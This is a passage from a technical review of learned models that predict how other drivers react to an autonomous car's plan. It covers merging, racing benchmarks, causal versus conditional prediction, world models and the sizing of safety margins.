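A model can mispredict the outcome of a plan even when each action in it is within the range of the training data. Tian and colleagues tested the effect of forbidding actions outside that range. In the two-room task, this reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%, but when a robot arm had to move a cube, the share stayed at 16%. Only 3% of the arm's actions had been out of range before the restriction, and the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Similarly, a merge could use only accelerations and steering angles within the training range but combine them in a way that the training data doesn't cover.

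Some planners restrict the whole trajectory instead. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) predicts other drivers' reactions to a few representative ego plans, then refines each plan without predicting again. Because the predictions were made for the original plans, the planner penalises each refined plan in proportion to how far it moves from its original. This assumes that drivers respond to the general intention of a manoeuvre and not to its details, which is plausible when a car is clearly changing lanes, but less so when a driver is undecided about yielding.

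### How errors grow along the plan

On the slip road, the model predicts that the driver behind will slow from 4 to 2 metres per second over two seconds. If the driver stays at 4 metres per second, the predicted position is wrong by half a centimetre after a tenth of a second. The error grows to half a metre after one second, 2 metres after two and 4 metres after three, which is all of the extra gap that the model predicted by then.

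The error is therefore largest at the end of the plan, when the ego car is in the lane and has no slack.

In this example, the error grows only because a wrong speed adds up over time. Models that use their own predictions as input can do worse. Agrawal and colleagues explain that a small early error can take the predicted state outside the training distribution, where the next prediction is less reliable. Training can also favour the early steps. Rabbani and colleagues gave later steps progressively less weight to emphasise near-term accuracy. This makes sense for a planner that will soon plan again, but it makes predictions for the end of each plan less accurate.

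Planning less far ahead reduces the largest errors. Kandel and Moura's controller starts with an untrained model and a very short plan, then lengthens the plan as data accumulate. But a merging car that plans only one second ahead may start to enter the lane without checking whether it will fit.

### What replanning can and cannot correct

A receding-horizon planner soon replans, so a prediction error three seconds ahead need not lead to a distance violation. After one second, the driver on the slip road is half a metre further forward than predicted and 1 metre per second faster. If the ego car is still outside the lane, the planner can cancel the merge when it replans.

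Replanning can help a lot when a failed attempt does little harm. In the two-room task of Tian and colleagues, an agent that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can try again. With the search limited to 10 rounds, the first plan solved 54% of the problems, and allowing a second plan from wherever the first one ended raised this to 88%. But a car that has pulled out in front of another may not be able to try again.

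Replanning updates the positions but does not necessarily improve the response model. Suppose the model always predicts that the other driver is about to yield. When the driver does not yield, the next plan starts from the new positions and relies on the same prediction. With each replan, the predicted braking moves later and the ego car gets closer to the other car.

Simulated on-ramp merges by Mustafa and colleagues show that replanning does not reliably prevent model errors from causing collisions. All their planners replanned as they drove, including the three that collided because they overestimated how much other drivers would yield. The planner that collided most often predicted other drivers' reactions only to its own previous plan. The full method also used a driver's recent motion to update the probability that the driver would refuse to yield. When a driver kept going, this probability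 rose quickly and the planner delayed the merge.

Even a model that learns from a refusal has to do so in time. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used simple classifiers to read predictions of other cars' positions from the internal activity of neural networks trained to drive in simulation. In near-collisions, usable predictions of the critical car's position often appeared too late. Correcting a wrong prediction inside a network often made its planned path safer. This evidence is indirect, because these networks do not solve an explicit problem with a distance constraint, but a planner with a response model faces the same time limit. Once the ego car is between two others, there may be no motion that restores the required distance.

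Replanning gives stronger protection when the learned part is in the cost and the constraints are known. Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, used a neural network to estimate a robot arm's costs beyond the end of its plan. The planner already had the obstacle's position and a model of the arm's motion. Replanning compensated for errors in the network, and the arm satisfied its constraints even outside the training distribution. With a learned response model, the error is in the distance constraint, so the planner can satisfy the predicted constraint at every step while the robot still comes too close to the other agent.

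### When the model underestimates the reaction

A pessimistic error can make the planning problem infeasible even when a safe plan exists. In the constructed merge, the ramp might be so short that the car must merge with a firmness *a* of at least 1. The true gap at *a* = 1 is 9 metres, so that merge is safe. But if the model predicts that the reaction adds only *a* metres instead of 3*a*, the predicted gap is 10 − 3*a*, or 7 metres at *a* = 1. Firmer merges have even smaller predicted gaps, so the planner finds no plan that satisfies the constraint.

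*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) compares errors in distance and in speed in a simulation where a robot has to get around a forbidden disc. With random noise added to its measured distances, the robot never reached the goal. It also stopped short when a network had learned the distances only from the area to the left of the disc, so predictions outside the training data are not always optimistic. When the distances were exact but the planner had the wrong speed for the robot, the robot reached the goal but broke the constraints in three of five runs.

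In the racing tests of Rabbani and colleagues, the solver found a plan from 70% of the 1,200 starting positions and reported that the problem was infeasible for 358. A method given the opponent's real cost function and constraints found a plan from 88%, so some of the failures were avoidable, though numerical problems in the solver may have caused some of them.

Engineers can train a predictor to avoid false infeasibility. *Decision-Aware Predictions for Right-Hand Side Parameters in Linear Programs* (2026) does this for simpler optimisation problems by requiring the known best solution to satisfy the predicted constraints during training. In a merge, the same approach would push the model to predict that other drivers will make more room, which could make violations more likely.

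Pessimistic errors are also harder to notice in use. If the planner wrongly rejects the merge, the car waits on the ramp, and its sensors collect no evidence of whether the driver would have made room. When the car does merge and the driver fails to yield, the sensors record a gap that is too small.

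## Can recorded behaviour show how others will react to a new plan?

Response models for merging learn from recordings of human drivers, who chose when to merge partly by watching the car they would merge in front of. A driver on a slip road is more likely to cut in if that car is already slowing for an unrelated reason. A model fitted to such recordings can learn that cutting in causes the other car to slow, even though in many recordings the slowing came first.

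### Seeing a merge and causing one

Let *x* mean that the ego agent cuts in, and *y* that the gap opens. *Conditioning* gives *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability that the gap opens in situations where the ego agent was seen to cut in. *Intervening* gives *p*(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability that the gap opens if an outside influence, such as a new planner, makes the ego agent cut in regardless of what the other driver is doing. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality.

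In an invented example, human drivers faced the same merge 200 times. In half the cases, the driver behind was already slowing to leave the motorway.

| | Already slowing | Not slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 100 | 100 |
| Ego driver cut in | 90 | 10 |
| Gap opened after a cut-in | 90 | 2 |
| Ego driver stayed out | 10 | 90 |
| Gap opened anyway | 10 | 0 |

The gap opened after 92 of the 100 cut-ins, so *p*(*y* | *x*) is 0.92. But a planner that always cuts in would meet both kinds of driver equally often, so *p*(*y* | do(*x*)) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. The gap would stay closed in 40% of its cut-ins, compared with 8% of the recorded ones.

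The recordings exaggerate the ego agent's influence even more. Cutting in raises the chance of a gap only from 50% to 60%, but it appears to raise it from 10% to 92% because the recorded gaps include those that slowing drivers would have left anyway.

A model that receives the other car's recent speeds can tell the two groups apart and predict a 100% chance of a gap for one and 20% for the other. Both predictions are correct for a planner. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, conditioning on a recorded action matches intervening to take that action only when the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond the history the model receives. Human drivers often break this condition by acting on things the log leaves out, such as a wave of the hand.

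Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, show a real case in which two cars in parallel lanes slow down for a traffic light. Their model uses one car's braking to help predict the other's, and they acknowledge that it cannot distinguish correlation from causation. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) describes an earlier planner, which assumes that the ego agent causes every change from what the other driver would have done without it. The paper acknowledges that a real driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead, but considers the assumption a useful approximation.

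### Reactions to motion not yet seen

A model can overestimate the ego agent's influence even when the log is complete. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) traces this to *conditional behaviour prediction*, in which a model predicts a second agent's trajectory from the ego agent's whole future trajectory. In training, the ego trajectory is the one the ego agent actually drove while reacting to the second agent, so its later part contains clues to what the second agent did earlier. If the ego agent sped through a junction after three seconds, the second agent had probably started to yield by then.

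This clue makes predictions on recorded data more accurate. But it is misleading when a planner tests a plan to speed through the junction, because the ego car would accelerate whether or not anyone had yielded. The model in effect predicts what the other driver would do if told the plan in advance.

Tang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the ego car at 5. Both normally follow a standard driving formula with random variation, and the car due to arrive sooner has right of way. The human-driven car has it here, because it is 1.9 seconds away and the ego car is 3 seconds away. The ego car's plan is instead to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second and reach the crossing point after 1.75 seconds, about an eighth of a second before the other car if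 that car held its speed.

In the prediction conditioned on this plan, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues simulated the ego car carrying out the plan whatever the human did, some of the human drivers did not yield, and there were collisions. Those who did yield began braking much later than in the conditional prediction.

This happens because, under the driving formula, the ego car would rarely accelerate like this unless the other car had already fallen back. Conditioning on the plan therefore gives most weight to cases where the other car had fallen back. The example is extreme because the plan is very unlike normal driving, but a planner searching for a quick route through a junction may well consider such plans.

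Their alternative, *interventional behaviour prediction*, aims to estimate *p*(*y* | do(*x*)). The second agent's predicted motion at each moment may depend on what the ego agent has done so far, but not on what it will do later. This can be done by feeding the plan into the network step by step, or by training a joint model of all agents' motion and then overwriting the ego agent's predicted motion with the plan.

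### Testing for leaks from the future

Tang and colleagues checked whether a real network had this fault by testing Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. Trajectron++ receives the ego trajectory step by step, but it also receives a summary of the whole trajectory at the start. The researchers split each six-second ego trajectory into three equal segments and used the Shapley value to measure how much each segment improved predictions for the first two seconds. The Shapley value averages the benefit of adding an input over every combination of the other inputs. Ego motion after two seconds should contribute nothing, since the second agent could not have seen it yet.

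Knowing the true ego trajectory reduced the average error over those two seconds by about 2.4 centimetres, and 39% of this reduction came from ego motion after the two seconds. Blocking the summary reduced the contribution of this later motion to almost zero.

Blocking the summary hardly affected position accuracy. The best of six predicted paths was off by 1.61 metres on average with or without the block, compared with 1.73 metres when the network received no ego trajectory. But on a score based on the probability the network assigned to the true outcome, the original network improved by 13.4% over the version without an ego trajectory, and the blocked one by only 4.8%. Ranking the networks by this score would therefore favour the one with the leak.

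Tang and colleagues did not connect either network to a planner, so their test does not show how often the leak would cause a distance violation. They expect the leak to matter mainly in highly interactive scenes, which are a small share of traffic, so the average effect of about a centimetre may understate the effect in those scenes.

The test also detects only one kind of error. In the merge example, the drivers who made room were slowing before the ego car cut in. A model not given their earlier speeds could pass the test and still predict a gap 92% of the time.

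### Models that react only to the past

Later predictors have built the rule about time order into how they generate motion. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) represents driving as a sequence of half-second movements, much as a language model represents text as a sequence of words. At each step, every agent's next movement depends only on movements that have already happened. The step length is realistic, since drivers generally need at least that long to lift off the accelerator when a car ahead brakes.

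Seff and colleagues also gave the model the ego agent's entire future trajectory. This raised a standard precision score by 8.2% over a model given no ego trajectory, compared with 3.7% for the step-by-step version. They say the larger gain came mostly from predictions that would make no sense as reactions.

Their example is an automated car stopped behind another car. In recordings, the car behind usually moves off because the car in front has moved. Given a plan in which the automated car drives forward, a model with access to the whole plan may predict that the car in front will move too. The planner could then treat driving into the stopped car as safe.

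*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) runs a learned driving policy for every car in a ten-second simulation, so reactions come after the actions that cause them. The planner in *INTERACT* predicts reactions to a few representative plans. To do this, Distelzweig and colleagues take an existing step-by-step predictor and, without retraining it, overwrite the ego car's movement with the planned one after every step. They call this "exact conditioning", but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention on the model, because later parts of the plan cannot change earlier predictions.

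Recordings may still leave out things that influenced both drivers, so Seff and colleagues explicitly make no claim to model causal relationships. Predicting step by step also lets errors compound, which is one reason Tolstaya and colleagues predicted whole trajectories at once.

### The case for conditional models

A planner that ignores its own influence on other drivers may never merge. Conditional models, which take one vehicle's future motion as an input, predict recorded interactions better than models without that input. On more than 8 million pairs of road users, Tolstaya and colleagues reduced the average error from 3.49 to 3.14 metres, about 10%, by giving the model one vehicle's true future motion. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found a similar improvement on Waymo's public recordings in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like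 Autonomous Driving*. When they used the model to choose among candidate trajectories, the choices were closer to what the human drivers had done than those made using a model that did not take the plan as input, and about as close as those made using everyone's true future motion.

Huang and colleagues accept that a recording shows the reaction to only one plan, but they argue that a network can learn reactions from many scenes, in which drivers made different plans, and apply them to a new scene. The argument is fair when similar scenes contain different plans and the model's inputs include the reasons the drivers chose differently. It is weaker for plans that few drivers tried. For some unusual plans, their model predicted that other cars would not react and would hit the ego car.

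They expect the planner to reject such plans, and it probably will when the model predicts a crash. But the model could also make too favourable a prediction for an unfamiliar plan, and a planner's search tends to select plans with errors of that kind.

A model that scores better on recordings can still be worse at predicting reactions to a new plan, because the score compares predictions only with what happened after the plan each driver chose. In the invented merge example, suppose one model predicts a gap after 92% of cut-ins and another predicts 60%. On new recordings of the same drivers, the first has a mean squared error of 0.074 and the second 0.176, even though the correct figure for a planner that always cuts in is 60%. More recordings of the same kind would only make it more certain that the first model has the lower error on them.

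The planning scores of Huang and colleagues have the same limitation, since they measure how closely the planner's choices match the recorded human ones. The planner never controlled a car, even in simulation, so no other car had to respond to its choices.

In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig and colleagues ran their planner in simulated traffic, changing only the source of its predictions. In 30 lane-change scenarios, it scored 89.1 out of 100 with predictions that depended on the ego vehicle's plan, 84.7 with the same network ignoring the plan, and 85.3 when it assumed constant speeds. On a set of difficult but less interactive scenarios, using the plan in the predictions made almost no difference. None of the three versions caused a collision in the lane changes, and the advantage over the network that ignored the plan came from faster progress. These results support using plan-dependent predictions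 to avoid getting stuck, but provide little evidence about safety when a real driver refuses to yield.

### Learning from actions that nobody took

The same questions apply to *world models*, which are networks that predict how a whole scene will develop, often as video, from past observations and the ego agent's actions. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a common design predicts the next observation from the observations and actions so far, which respects time order. But Ma, Huang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) that accepting an action as input is not enough for a model to identify how the world would respond to an action nobody took. That requires explicit causal assumptions, supported where possible by interactive simulation or experiments.

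An experiment would solve the problem in the invented merge example. If the ego car decided by coin toss whether to cut in, the recordings would show a gap after about 60% of cut-ins, because the decision would no longer depend on the other driver. Doing this in real traffic would mean deliberately cutting in front of drivers who are not slowing.

Zhang and colleagues instead study what would have happened in one past episode if the ego car had acted differently. To answer this, a model also needs evidence of what happened later in that episode. A planner neither has nor needs that evidence, because it is choosing what to do next. Zhang and colleagues also assume that other road users do not react during the second or so being predicted, so the experiments cannot show whether a model predicts reactions correctly.

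Some world models do not represent reactions even over longer periods. *BirdDreams* (2026) reports that an earlier system, OmniDreams, replayed the recorded motion of other cars even when the ego car did something new. Human raters found the other cars' behaviour more realistic in the newer model, but they could only judge whether a reaction looked plausible, not whether the real driver would have reacted that way.

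Recordings also contain few bad outcomes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) notes that risky interactions in the usual datasets almost always end safely. The researchers gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, the scene half a second before each of 100 real crashes, along with the path the ego car then took. Vista predicted a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In their predictions, the other vehicle sometimes vanished or sped away, and the ego car often left the path it had been given. A model trained on both ordinary driving and crash videos predicted a collision in 86% of the scenes, but also in 8% of harmless clips from the same source.

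The new model had an advantage because it was trained on other videos from the dataset that supplied the crashes. Half a second before impact, most of the outcome also depends on motion already under way, so this is a limited test of predicted reactions. Still, the optimism affected decisions. In 200 difficult scenes from recorded driving, where a benchmark's evaluator passed only one of two candidate trajectories, choosing with the new model scored 0.78, compared with 0.64 for Vista. In six trials with a pedestrian dummy crossing the road, the new model favoured braking at every tested moment after the dummy stepped out, while Vista favoured it at 30% of them.

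Simulators can supply the outcomes that recordings lack by replaying the same situation with different actions. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) replayed 606 driving situations with 13 ego actions each, including braking, accelerating and steering to either side. A model given both the history and the action predicted the ego car's path with an average error of 2.2 metres, compared with 4.2 metres from the history alone and 4.9 metres from the action alone. It also chose better actions than a fixed preference learned from the training data.

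However, when Khanzada and colleagues added a check meant to keep a minimum separation despite prediction errors, it rejected every alternative to the expert's own action. The other road users were also simulated, so even a perfect score would show only that the model had learned how the simulator's traffic reacts.

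## How often do experiments find distance violations?

In the racing benchmark of Rabbani and colleagues, about 7% of the plans that relied on a learned response model broke the distance constraint. A planner that knew the other car's goals broke it slightly more often, so model error is not the only possible cause. It is unclear from the paper whether the check used the other car's real motion or the motion the model predicted, so the 7% could be a rate of actual violations or of predicted ones.

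Two other simulation studies tested planners against drivers who did something the planners did not expect. Neither reports a violation rate, but in one, a wrong belief about a driver led to what would have been a crash.

### The racing benchmark

Two small simulated cars race along a quarter-circle track 5.5 metres long and can move up to half a metre to either side of the centreline. Their top speed is 2 metres per second, so each car can travel up to a metre in a half-second plan. Their positions must stay at least 0.25 metres apart. Each car's front and rear axles are 0.26 metres apart, so two cars nose to tail could satisfy this constraint and still overlap. The constraint makes more sense for cars that are side by side.

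The researchers set aside a fifth of their 27,067 trajectory samples for validation. The model's average position error on these samples was 2.5 centimetres, and it was mostly sideways (2.36 centimetres across the track and 0.77 along it). Sideways errors matter most when one car is alongside the other. If the average covers every step, it includes the start of each sample, where the error is zero because the model receives the second car's current state. Errors at the end of the half-second are therefore probably larger than the average.

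The paper also reports that the worst constraint violation in the validation samples was 0.0331 square metres. The unit is square metres because the program compares squared distances. The required squared distance is 0.0625, so the squared distance in the worst sample was 0.0294. The cars were therefore about 0.17 metres apart, 8 centimetres too close. This test used the model alone, without a planner. The researchers presumably measured from the ego car's path in the sample to the second car's predicted position, as they did in training. If so, the model sometimes predicts that the second car will come too close, even though training penalised such predictions.

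### Sixty violations in 840 plans

For the main test, Rabbani and colleagues used 1,200 random starting positions that were not in the training data. From each position, they ran the planner with the learned model, as well as two methods that are given the second car's cost function and constraints.

One of these methods, DGSQP, solves for both cars' plans together. In each round, it replaces the real problem with a simpler one that has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, then uses the solution to adjust both plans (Zhu and Borrelli, 2024, *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach*). The other method, iterative best response (IBR), optimises one car's plan while holding the other's fixed, then swaps, and repeats until the plans stop changing.

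| Planner | Plans found from 1,200 starts | Plans that broke the constraint | Share of plans found | Plans that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned response model | 840 (70.0%) | 60 | 7.14% | 780 |
| IBR, full information | 1,061 (88.4%) | 89 | 8.39% | 972 |
| DGSQP, full information | 744 (62.0%) | 6 | 0.81% | 738 |

The paper gives the violation rates only as percentages. These must be percentages of the plans found, because percentages of all 1,200 starts would not give whole numbers of violations. For example, the learned model's rate of 7.14% equals 60 of the 840 plans it found, but it would equal 85.7 of the 1,200 starts. As percentages of all starts, the rates are 5.0% for the learned model, 7.4% for IBR and 0.5% for DGSQP.

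These lower figures make the results look better than they are, because they count starts with no plan as having no violation. With the learned model, the solver reported that the problem was infeasible from 358 starts (29.8%) and failed for other numerical reasons from two more. A real car in one of those positions would still have to act, but the benchmark does not include that action.

The difference between the learned model and IBR is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance. DGSQP's violation rate is too low to be due to chance. However, DGSQP failed to find a plan from 456 starts, and if those were mostly the difficult ones, the starts it did solve were easier than those the other methods solved. Comparing violation rates on the starts that all three methods solved would settle this, but the paper compares only costs on those starts. DGSQP also produced the fewest plans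 that kept the constraint, so its low violation rate does not make it the most useful method here.

IBR calculates the second car's reaction from that car's actual cost function, so errors in a learned model cannot explain IBR's 89 violations. One possible cause is that IBR stopped too early. Zhu and Borrelli warn that methods of this kind can converge slowly, yet IBR typically stopped after only two rounds in the racing test, perhaps before the two cars' plans were fully consistent with each other. Numerical problems could also have caused some of the 60 violations with the learned model.

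### Real or predicted motion?

Rabbani and colleagues counted a violation when the smallest separation between the two cars over the whole plan was below 0.25 metres. They do not say where the second car's positions came from. The positions may be the predictions that the solver returns along with the ego plan, or they may come from a separate calculation of what the second car would really do.

The checks seem more likely to have used predicted positions than real ones, though the evidence is not conclusive. The appendix says that they used "returned trajectories", and the paper never mentions simulating the second car's real reaction to a finished plan. The paper also reports that in successful runs the largest breach of any constraint, including the distance constraint, was usually close to the solver's numerical tolerance. This would be expected if the check used the same predicted positions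 as the solver. Real positions typically differ from predicted ones by a couple of centimetres, so checking against them should have revealed some much larger breaches.

If the check did use predicted motion, the 60 violations are plans that the solver accepted even though the predicted separation was already too small. Some may be trivial, because the count includes any separation below 0.25 metres, while the researchers set a tolerance of one millionth. Applied to squared distance, that tolerance allows a shortfall of about 0.002 millimetres at this range. The researchers describe the violations as small, but the text gives no sizes.

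In that case, the 7.14% does not measure how often a wrong prediction would bring real cars too close together. A plan with a predicted separation of exactly 0.25 metres would pass the check even if the real separation were 0.22 metres. Since optimised plans often leave only the minimum required distance, the real rate could be considerably higher than 7%.

If the check instead used a calculated reaction, the result depends on how the second car's motion was chosen. In the full-information methods, both cars must respect the distance constraint. A second car that gave its best response to the ego plan would therefore move away whenever it could, so a violation would mean that the ego plan had left it no room. This would be a fair test for attentive racing drivers, but less informative about a driver who has not noticed the merging car.

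The same uncertainty affects the comparison of costs. On starts that both the learned model and a given full-information method solved, the learned model's plans tended to have a slightly lower cost for the ego car. But that cost includes a penalty for the second car's progress. If the researchers calculated the penalty from predicted progress, a model that wrongly predicts that the second car will hold back would make a plan's cost look lower than it is.

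### What the racing test leaves out

The tests used a single track and starting conditions that matched the training data, so the results do not show how much worse the model would do on another track or against a driver with a different style.

The evaluation was also *open-loop*, meaning the planner made one half-second plan from each start and no car drove it. A rate per plan cannot be converted into a rate per race or per kilometre, because a car that replans may correct an error or repeat it. Some older evidence suggests that replanning helps. Le Cleac'h and colleagues report that their planner, ALGAMES, interacted safely in simulation with drivers who broke its assumption of a Nash equilibrium, as long as it updated its plans fast enough.

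The racing planner is not yet fast enough to replan at every 0.05-second step. With the learned model, its median planning time was about 17 times too long, and 5% of its plans took more than 2.2 seconds. The full-information methods were also too slow. The fastest, IBR, would have to be about five times faster, and DGSQP took more than 7 seconds for its slowest 5% of plans.

The researchers did not test the safety measures they recommend, so the study does not show how many of the 60 violations a given margin would have prevented, or how many more starts it would have made infeasible.

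The design also makes it impossible to separate model error from other causes of violations. Separating them would require running the same planner twice, once with the learned model and once with the second car's exact best response, and comparing the violations. In their later paper on best-response maps, Rabbani and colleagues ran a similar test on the two agents pulling a cart. They added errors of known size to an exact response model and found that the distance between the resulting plan and the true equilibrium grew roughly in proportion to the error. The cart problem has no distance constraint, so there were no violations to count, but the same procedure on the race track would show how the violation rate depends on the size of the error.

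### A wrong belief about a stubborn driver

A merging study gives clearer evidence about a wrong response model, because the cars actually drive in the simulation. *Learning MPC for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Evens, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2021) placed an ego car beside a 3-metre gap between two cars in the next lane. All three cars were 4 metres long and travelling at 5 metres per second, and a stationary vehicle blocked the ego car's lane about 40 metres ahead. The car in front of the gap held its speed. The second agent was the driver behind the gap, whose cost function balanced staying close to the car in front against the effort of speeding up or slowing down. The "stubborn" driver put 500 times as much weight on staying close as the "courteous" one.

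The ego planner calculated the driver's reaction from an assumed cost function rather than a trained network. A wrong belief meant using the courteous weight for a stubborn driver, or the reverse. The planner looked 3 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.2 seconds, and each run lasted 55 steps, or 11 seconds. Evens and colleagues ran each combination of behaviour and belief first with the belief fixed, then with a planner that updated its belief as it drove.

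| Actual driver | Initial belief | Largest violation, fixed belief | Largest violation, updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | Courteous | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Courteous | Stubborn | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Stubborn | Courteous | 3.667 | 0.009 |
| Stubborn | Stubborn | 0.010 | 0.010 |

These numbers are products of four distances, so they are not in metres. The constraint in this study only forbids the cars to overlap, so the required distance is effectively zero. The program checks whether any corner of one car, or the middle of its front, is inside the other car. If a point is inside, the program multiplies the point's distances from the other car's four sides. If the point is outside, the result is zero. In a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, the product is largest at the centre, where it is 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 4.

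If the table reports the largest single product, with distances in metres, then a value of 3.667 means that a corner or the nose of one car came within about 60 centimetres of the other car's centre, and real cars would have crashed well before that. The paper says only that the manoeuvre violated the collision constraints and was dangerous. The values of 0.009 and 0.010 are about the size of the solver's tolerance and probably mean very little.

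Both cars' plans seem to have depended on the other car giving way. The ego planner modeled the driver as courteous and predicted that the driver would make room, so it planned to move into the gap. The stubborn driver's controller used the ego car's real cost function. When the ego planner also modeled the driver correctly, the ego car waited for the driver to pass, and the driver's controller presumably predicted that it would wait this time too. Replanning five times a second did not prevent the overlap, because every new plan used the same wrong weight.

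The opposite mistake was safe but inefficient. When the ego planner mistook a courteous driver for a stubborn one, it at first drove on beside the other two cars without trying to merge. It then slowed as it approached the stationary vehicle and merged behind the driver who would have let it in. The combined cost for the two cars was about twice as high as with the correct belief (74.6 against 36.2).

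The planner updated its belief by adjusting the assumed weights so that the driver's latest action came closer to being optimal, without changing the weights too much at once. The estimates did not settle on the true values, but the predictions became good enough to avoid the dangerous merge. In the run where the driver was stubborn but the planner initially believed the driver was courteous, the combined cost fell from 125.5 to 44.5, almost the same as when the planner started with the right belief.

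The conditions were favourable for learning. At 5 metres per second, the ego car had more than seven seconds before it reached the stationary vehicle, and the planner's model could represent the simulated driver once it had the right weights. Evens and colleagues acknowledge that treating every driving style as a choice of weights in one formula is restrictive. Because the table describes one run per combination, the study shows that a wrong belief can cause a serious violation, but not how often it would.

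### Cars that steer at the ego car

Drivers can also react in ways that a model of ordinary traffic leaves out. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) compared 16 hand-written planners with the learned planner of UniAD, a system of neural networks that turns camera images into a planned path. The tests covered 436 simulated scenarios, some with cars that try to hit the ego car. All the planners received the same information from UniAD's networks, including where other cars were and a forecast of their motion over the next 6 seconds.

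The best hand-written planner first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles. It then optimises speed and steering, comparing the ego car's planned position at each moment with the forecast position of every other car. This distance check uses learned forecasts, but they do not change with the plan being considered, as a response model's would.

The simulator, HUGSIM (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024), renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives. Each of its aggressive cars generates a set of trajectories that it could physically drive and predicts the ego car's path from the ego car's current state. It then picks the trajectory that comes closest to the predicted path without hitting anyone else, and repeats the process as the ego car moves. In effect, it chooses the best response to the ego car's predicted motion for a driver who wants to minimise the distance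 between them.

HUGSIM's driving score runs from 0 to 100. It is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average score for the drive, which accounts for collisions, leaving the drivable area, time to collision and comfort. In Look's runs, a collision also ended the drive.

Over all scenarios, the best hand-written planner scored 41.8 and UniAD's planner scored 32.0. The hand-written planner's advantage was largest with stationary cars (45.4 against 26.6) and oncoming cars (30.3 against 12.5). It had no advantage with cars that steered at the ego car (12.9 against 13.9). The standard error of this difference is 2.8 points, so the hand-written planner could be modestly better or worse in these scenarios, but an advantage as large as the one with oncoming cars is very unlikely.

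Look's explanation is that the forecasts missed the attacking car's turn towards the ego car. The planner kept clear of the attacking car's predicted position, so whether the two cars collided depended on timing. In the cases where the hand-written planner lost most, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the attacking car arrived, while the hand-written planner's slower car was hit.

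The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate it from other possible causes. Look did not rerun the scenarios with perfect forecasts, and even perfect forecasts might not have been enough, because an attacking car changes its path when the ego car does. The planner's clearance margins may also have been unsuitable, since Look tuned them on recordings of ordinary driving and used them unchanged in HUGSIM.

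The score is also a poor substitute for a count of violations because it combines safety with progress and comfort. Look gives no separate crash count for the attacking cars. Across all scenario types, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. Of those runs, the best hand-written planner completed the route in 31 and also hit a car in 131. Look did not test the planners with the simulator's true car positions, so it cannot show whether bad perception or bad planning caused the crashes they shared.

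Drivers on real roads rarely aim at other cars, so these scenarios are weak evidence of how often ordinary merges go wrong. They are more useful for testing how a planner behaves when it fails to predict the reaction that matters, and so far no planner has done well. In the hardest group of scenarios, where most of the inserted cars steer at the ego car, the best hand-written planner scored 13.0 out of 100. Five learned systems that other researchers had tested on the same scenarios scored between 6.3 and 14.1.

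## How large must the safety margin be?

An optimised plan often leaves no spare distance, so even a small optimistic error can break the distance constraint. To prevent this, engineers add a safety margin *m* and require

‖*p*₁(*k*) − *p*₂(*k*)‖ ≥ *d* + *m*

at every planned step. If the position error is no larger than *m*, the true separation is then at least *d*. The hard part is knowing how large the error could be for a plan that the car has not driven yet. There are four common ways to set *m*, and each makes a different assumption about that error.

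### A fixed buffer or a worst-case bound

A *fixed buffer* adds the same distance to every plan, assuming that errors will stay below it. The average error is a poor guide to how large the buffer should be. For example, the racing network built by Rabbani and colleagues has a root-mean-square error of 2.5 centimetres. If its errors are roughly normally distributed, about a third of them are larger than that.

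A buffer also helps little when the prediction is badly wrong. Zhu, Busch and colleagues (2022), in *A Gaussian Process Model for Opponent Prediction in Autonomous Racing*, raced two tenth-scale cars, one trying to overtake while the other blocked. In one version, the planner predicted that the car in front would only try to get round the track quickly, and kept an extra 14 centimetres from each predicted position. In ten races, the car behind overtook three times and collided seven times, five of them seriously. The predictions left out the blocking, so the buffer was often in the wrong place.

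A *worst-case bound* sets *m* to the largest error that could occur. If the bound is correct, the distance constraint is guaranteed to hold. But such bounds can be very large. On the slip road, the model predicts that the driver behind will travel 8 metres in the next three seconds while slowing to make room. If the driver instead speeds up by 1 metre per second every second, the car travels 16.5 metres. The margin at three seconds would have to be 8.5 metres, which is more than the predicted gap.

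A learned network does not come with a worst-case error bound, and the largest error in the test data can't serve as one because the next driver may do something worse. Some planners avoid needing a bound by listing the decisions a driver could make and keeping their distance under all of them. Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025) tested this approach in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, using a simulation in which two tractor-trailers approach a crossing with no traffic rules and the human driver either brakes or drives on. The worst-case planner never broke the distance constraint in 10,000 runs, but it never crossed first either. A second planner knew the true probability of each decision and accepted a 5% chance of a violation at each step. It crossed first in 50% of runs and came closer than the required 0.6 metres in 4.9%.

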